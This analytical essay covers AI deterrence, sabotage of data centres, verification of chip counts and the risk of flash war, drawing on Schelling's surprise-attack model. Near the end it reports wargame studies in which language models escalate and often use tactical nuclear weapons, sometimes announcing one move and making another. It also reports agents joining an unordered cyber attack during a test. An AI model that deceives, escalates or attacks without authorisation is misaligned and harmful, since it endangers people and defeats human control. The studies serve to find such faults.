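Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could follow a rival's progress, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily and most AI companies have weak security. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold is less confident. Outsiders can watch chips and buildings, he argues, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

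False alarms could start a war. Suppose one in 50 suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly classify 90 per cent of real bids and 90 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 50 projects, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and 4.9 harmless ones. A state that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about five times out of six.

A red line, a threshold that would trigger an attack, might reduce such mistakes. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at thousands of AI agents doing fully automated research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, objects that automation increases gradually. If agents do 60 per cent of the research this year and 70 per cent next year, there is no obvious moment to attack. Some critics also think recursion could produce superintelligence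 within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter too. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyber attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a company could automate most of its research without any visible change outside its offices.

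MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these activities more easily, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of AI as well as the dangerous projects.

### What sabotage can stop

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model during it, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the latest one. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two AI war games, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress. These games are weak evidence because the players had to guess how well sabotage would work.

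Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying some of them would gain the attacker only a little time if new chips kept arriving. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, roughly the recent pace worldwide, and an attack destroys half of it. Deliveries on the old schedule would replace the lost chips in about five months, if the country had somewhere to put them.

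An attacker could prolong the shortage by cutting off the supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do for months or years. But a strike would not remove what researchers have learned. If better algorithms keep doubling what each chip can do every six months, the rate Eth and Davidson estimate, a state that lost half its chips could do as much work after six months as it did before the strike.

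A delay could still be very valuable. An attack that delayed the United States by five months might eliminate most of its six-and-a-half-month lead over China. The attack would achieve much less if the American response delayed China's project by just as long.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

Iran attacked American-owned data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it. Its drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. Another drone struck near a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

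AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if a fire or power cut disables one. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so many customers' backup plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Rented computers, file storage and databases stopped working, and banking apps and company services in the region went down. The water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment.

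| 2026 | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March | Two of three zones offline | One zone damaged |
| April | AWS expects repairs to take several months | A second zone fails, and the whole region goes offline |
| Early September | More than 130 services disrupted, five restored | 140 services disrupted, five restored |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone lost for good | Data held only in this region lost for good |

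The September service figures come from *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS was still repairing the other two zones in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, many by restoring backups.

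The strikes support the premise that sabotage is possible, because a few drones put data centres out of action for more than six months. AI data centres are usually larger and far more expensive, at an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion, which would buy about 140,000 Shahed drones at $35,000 each.

But these sites were within 200 miles of Iran, and the war had already started. China would find it much harder to reach a data centre in Virginia, and would have to start a war with the United States to do so. The attack also disabled the buildings for much longer than it disrupted their customers.

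The strikes have made the Gulf less attractive for AI. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati officials had raised the idea of building underground. But Amazon and Microsoft kept their plans to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

### Agents running in many places

AI agents are even easier to move than a bank's records, because their operator can copy the model to every site in advance. An attack on one building then destroys only the chips there and any unsaved work.

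Suppose a state has 100 equally sized data centres that together can run ten million agents. If a rival destroys 60 of them, the other 40 can still run four million. A government that needs only one million agents for its military and research work can move them all to the surviving sites and cut off commercial users such as shops and advertisers. The rival would have to destroy more than 90 sites before the government lost any of the agents it needed most.

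Small sites are also harder to identify. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts if it were as power-efficient as Huawei's Horinger data centre, and some factories use at least that much. Many sites would serve hospitals and banks as well as the government, so attacking them would harm civilians. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building data centres in remote areas to avoid this, but cloud companies generally want theirs close to busy commercial centres.

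A cyber attack might reach many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A state that ran the same software at all its sites could lose most of its agents in the same way. But operators could reload the software within days or weeks, much faster than AWS could rebuild in Bahrain. MIRI adds that data centres have different hardware and different owners, who could switch their machines off once they noticed an attack.

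The threat of sabotage therefore works best against a project that trains its next model at a few very large sites, and is much weaker against a state whose advantage comes from running millions of agents it already has. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, one defender of MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their chips in a few places so that each remained vulnerable. But a government that expected an attack would have a reason to spread its chips out.

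### Escalation

The fourth premise, that each side understands the danger to its own projects, is also uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. The 2018 American nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a very damaging cyber attack. China might decide that American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear retaliation, and the United States might then treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

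Each side could also attack first out of fear that the other was about to attack its data centres. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these fears with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, starting with minor sabotage, so that a rival has several chances to back down before anyone fires a missile.

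Mazarr would prefer to make attacks pointless. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience also has a drawback, because it takes away the means of stopping a rival that is close to dominance. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends mostly on whether AI can produce a sudden, decisive lead, which Mazarr thinks unlikely and Hendrycks thinks plausible.

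### What earlier treaties counted

States could limit computing power by agreement instead of threatening to destroy it. Arms treaties have usually limited objects that the other side could count from outside, because governments don't trust each other's promises.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty stopped an expensive race in battleships, but navies could still build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches. Several navies then built cruisers up to those limits. Tonnage was also hard to check from outside, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed. Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

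In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to an agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to hide their silos or interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so 550 launchers carried 1,650 warheads.

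A cap on chips could have the same weakness as SALT, because a more efficient model lets a state run more agents without adding a chip. The cap also wouldn't stop a state from running fewer agents at higher speed, or putting them to military use sooner than its rival.

The two countries would also struggle to agree on a ratio. China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that preserved America's present advantage of roughly seven to one, and the United States would be unlikely to accept equality after spending so much to get ahead.

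### Counting chips and checking their use

Chips are much smaller and more numerous than battleships. But only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count them there and give each a serial number. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

| Method | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory | How many new ones a country receives | Misses old and smuggled chips |
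| Checking each chip's location | Whether it is where its owner claims | Doesn't show who is using it |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres | Misses small or disguised ones |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips are there and what they are running | Puts military and commercial secrets at risk |

A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Light in fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If a chip registered in Singapore were actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a computer in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. Someone who extracted the chip's secret code could cheat by putting a small computer in Singapore to answer for it.

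A country may use chips located outside its borders. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. A treaty that counted only the chips inside China would miss that computing power.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a declared site. If 1 per cent of the chips were running forbidden jobs, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Deciding which jobs to forbid is much harder, because an AI agent looking for flaws in its own country's software does almost the same work as one looking for flaws in a rival's. States could therefore enforce a treaty limit on the number of chips more easily than a ban on using them for war.

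### Whether counting suits a general-purpose technology

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued that it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email. In their view, inspectors can't set ceilings on chip time, model weights, engineers or electricity. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles, while American law would force the United States to comply. They prefer to deny China chips through export controls. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section that makes the argument about counting.

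They are right about weights, which anyone can copy, but their argument is weaker for chips. They call hardware the most visible point of control and want export controls to cover chips that companies have already sold. The United States would need to track chips to enforce such controls, just as it would under a treaty. Their examples of smuggling are evidence against both export controls and a treaty, although export controls don't depend on China keeping a promise.

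The general-purpose objection is stronger when it concerns a cap's effect on civilian uses. The Washington treaty could limit battleships and leave nearly all merchant shipping alone, but armies and hospitals can use the same chips. A treaty capping computing power would have to limit civilian AI as well, or let each state keep a large reserve that it could quickly turn to military use.

Counting also doesn't have to be perfect if the limit is high. Suppose a state uses its full allowance and hides another 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as smugglers may already have brought into China. It would exceed a cap of one million by 66 per cent, but a cap of ten million by only 6.6 per cent. The higher cap would, however, let each side legally run about a hundred million agents.

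## Speed and the risk of unintended war

A cap on chips would not stop two rivals from acting faster, and haste can start a war that neither government wants. The danger depends on what each side expects to lose by waiting.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether fear could grow in this way between two perfectly rational governments.

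In his model, a government gets 1 if neither side attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A government that attacks alone gets h, and its victim gets −h. Each side also has some chance p of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. A government can then expect the following payoffs:

waiting: (1 − p) − ph

attacking: (1 − p)h

The table shows one government's payoffs with a small and a large first-strike advantage. The last two rows assume a 20 per cent chance that its rival attacks by mistake.

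| | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 1 | 1 |
| It attacks alone | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Only its rival attacks | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff from waiting | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Expected payoff from attacking | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Both governments prefer peace in both columns, but with the larger advantage each does better by attacking. Waiting is better only while p is below 1 − h, which is 50 per cent in the first column and 10 per cent in the second.

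Speed can make both numbers worse. It raises h if faster weapons let an attacker destroy more before its victim responds, and it raises p if leaders have less time to check a warning.

Schelling found that rational governments that know each other's p either both hold back or both attack, without fear building up step by step. If p is below the limit on both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and both know it. If p is above the limit on even one side, the other will attack to protect itself, so both attack. A small change in p or h can therefore turn a safe situation into certain war.

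He also considered a version in which the two sides take turns, and each turn carries a small chance of a mistaken attack. If that chance is 1 per cent, the cumulative chance reaches 10 per cent after 11 turns and 50 per cent after 69. A government that expects too many turns attacks on its first turn. Forces with shorter decision cycles fit more turns into a crisis of the same length, so they would need a lower chance of error per turn to be equally safe.

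Fear builds up between rivals if people act out of nervousness instead of calculation. It can also build up through warning systems. A government that expects an attack would rather accept some false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers, than miss a real attack, and its readiness to act on false alarms gives its rival more to fear. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent.

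Schelling later applied this reasoning to the outbreak of the First World War. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard to stop. Stopping was also dangerous, because a country that paused while its neighbour continued could lose the war in its first weeks.

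### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

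Petrov reported a malfunction. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, and he didn't fully trust the satellites, which were new. Ground radar didn't confirm the launches. The false alarm came from sunlight reflected off clouds, which the satellites had registered as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov could not have launched any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But a program that passed on every warning with a high reliability rating would have reported an attack. Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he considered what an enemy would sensibly do, which was not in the satellite data. A modern AI model might reason in the same way, or recognise that the satellite had detected reflected sunlight.

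Extra minutes also let people check one sensor against another. Suppose satellites give a false alarm on one day in 100, and ground radar independently does the same. Officers who have time to check only the satellites will face three or four false alarms a year, while officers who can wait for both will see both give a false alarm on the same day about once in 27 years.

### From flash crash to flash war

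Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate by reacting to each other too fast for people to step in. The idea comes from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

American regulators traced the crash to an investment company's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the market's volume, so the first program sold faster.

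A computer at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares, some at a cent a share. Regulators introduced automatic halts for shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

Nobody had intended a crash. The investment company only wanted to sell its contracts. American prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with fake orders, but he was trying to make money.

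Something similar could happen if two navies sent armed drones into the same strait. One side might program its drones to move closer when the enemy's do, and to fire if an enemy radar locks on to them. The other might program its drones to lock on to anything that comes close. Each side's rules make sense on their own, but together they could turn a patrol into a battle in seconds.

Horowitz argued in 2019 that fear of losing at machine speed could be dangerous. Leaders who expect to lose within minutes have a reason to strike first, or to let their weapons act without human approval. But he thought that armed forces would hesitate to use weapons they couldn't control.

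The Chicago exchange could stop all the traders at once because they used its computers and had agreed to its rules. No authority can halt two armed forces in this way, or cancel a missile strike afterwards. If only one side's drones paused for five seconds, the other side could destroy them in that time. Two governments could agree to program in the same pause, but neither could easily check the other's software, which engineers might change within an hour.

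A direct line between governments is the nearest substitute. In September 2026 the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to notify each other of AI threats, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Even a good hotline would help only if a crisis lasted long enough for people to use it.

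### Using speed to gain time

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, officers need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, and sending an order takes another five. A president then has 13 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the confirmation to two minutes, the president has 23.

Some analysts think AI could reduce nuclear risk in this way, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The article also warns that AI could outpace human judgement unless governments build in delays and ways for people to override it.

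AI can give leaders more time to decide by speeding up analysis, but armed forces may use that time to strike sooner instead. Commanders in a targeting cycle are usually under pressure to do so. A rival could also cancel the gain by using AI to attack faster or to hide its preparations.

AI might also discourage surprise attacks by making their success harder to predict, for example if both sides use it to create convincing decoys. In Schelling's model, an attacker with only a 50 per cent chance of achieving surprise gains, on average, half as much from attacking. If h falls from 0.9 to 0.45 on both sides, waiting remains the better choice until the chance of a mistaken attack reaches 55 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. But the Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty could also lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, which might cause new crises.

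### Wargames with machines

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling complained that novelists had publicly described accidental war more explicitly than analysts had. The same problem remains with AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Researchers have therefore used games to study the question.

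RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded partly automated forces in a future conflict in East Asia. Players could choose how independently their machines acted, and some gave them more independence to show resolve. The speed of the automated systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game showed how a signal meant to deter an enemy could make an accident more likely, though a single game can't show how often this would happen.

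*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which language models made decisions for eight imaginary countries. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the countries could choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment covered five models and three starting situations, including an invasion and a cyber attack.

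All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and often started arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are long out of date, so the results serve mainly as a baseline.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. A model could announce one move and make another, so its opponent had to judge whether to believe the announcement.

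In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when losing, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to back down.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew a game would end after a set number of turns. This fits Schelling's warning about haste only loosely, because the deadline gave the model a reason to win territory before the game ended, whereas a leader facing incoming missiles has less time to think.

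Newer and more capable models evidently didn't avoid nuclear weapons in these games. But the 95 per cent figure doesn't estimate what would happen in a real crisis, because Payne chose the situations and the available moves, and the models may have treated the games as fiction. Real leaders have gone through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and neither experiment included human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did compare models with security experts in the same wargame, and found that the two groups broadly agreed but often differed on particular actions.

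The games also leave out much of what armed forces would do with a model, such as having officers check its advice or limiting what it can control. The games are more useful for finding specific faults that developers can try to correct, such as a tendency to escalate near a deadline.

Outside such games, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face without orders from anyone during a cyber security test in July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

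### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made one clear statement about AI and nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point, and KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had done so.

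This promise should be fairly easy to keep. A human decision takes minutes, but a government whose missiles would survive an attack gains little by saving that time. Leaders also have a strong interest in keeping that decision for themselves.

A promise to leave the final decision to humans doesn't ensure that leaders have accurate information when they make it. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited by the Modern War Institute, points out that phrases such as "human in the loop" often don't make clear whether people must also assess the warnings. If a program had done Petrov's job of assessing missile warnings in 1983, Soviet leaders could still have made the final decision, but they might have been told only that an attack was under way.

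Other nuclear states may also make different choices about automating retaliation. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A weak state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate retaliation than the United States does.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

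Donald Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

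This was a change from September, when Trump said before a meeting with Xi that he didn't intend to negotiate limits on AI. But VOA reports that the new understanding did not appear in any written statement. The wording about military decisions comes from Bessent, while the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

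The terms are also vague. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance or which actions count as major.

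A promise about "any military decisions" could cover the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, which would be useless if they had to wait for a person. Limiting the promise to "major military actions" would let armed forces keep such weapons. But a flash war would probably begin with small actions, such as one drone firing at another, so both governments could keep the narrower promise and still find themselves in a battle that neither had ordered.

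Even for major actions, the understanding doesn't specify how much thought a human decision requires. An officer could comply by studying a plan for a day or by approving a thousand targets with one click. Planned offensives leave plenty of time for review, so commanders would lose little by keeping to the understanding in those cases. They will be under much more pressure to break it when missiles are approaching or an AI agent is taking over a network.

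The Chinese and American militaries are also trying to act faster. Liao told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions sooner than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might rely on the machine's advice. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

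Schelling saw a similar problem with agreements to make warning systems less sensitive. The important part of such an agreement is a rule for future decisions, which the other side can't see. If one side breaks the rule, it may start a war, and by then it is too late to complain or demand compensation.

He thought the two sides might have to rely on changes they could observe, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack and better warning systems. A rich country might benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system, because fewer false alarms would make both safer. Forces that can survive a first strike also help, whatever either side has promised about its software. If such forces reduce h from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of a mistaken attack can be five times as high before striking first becomes the better choice.
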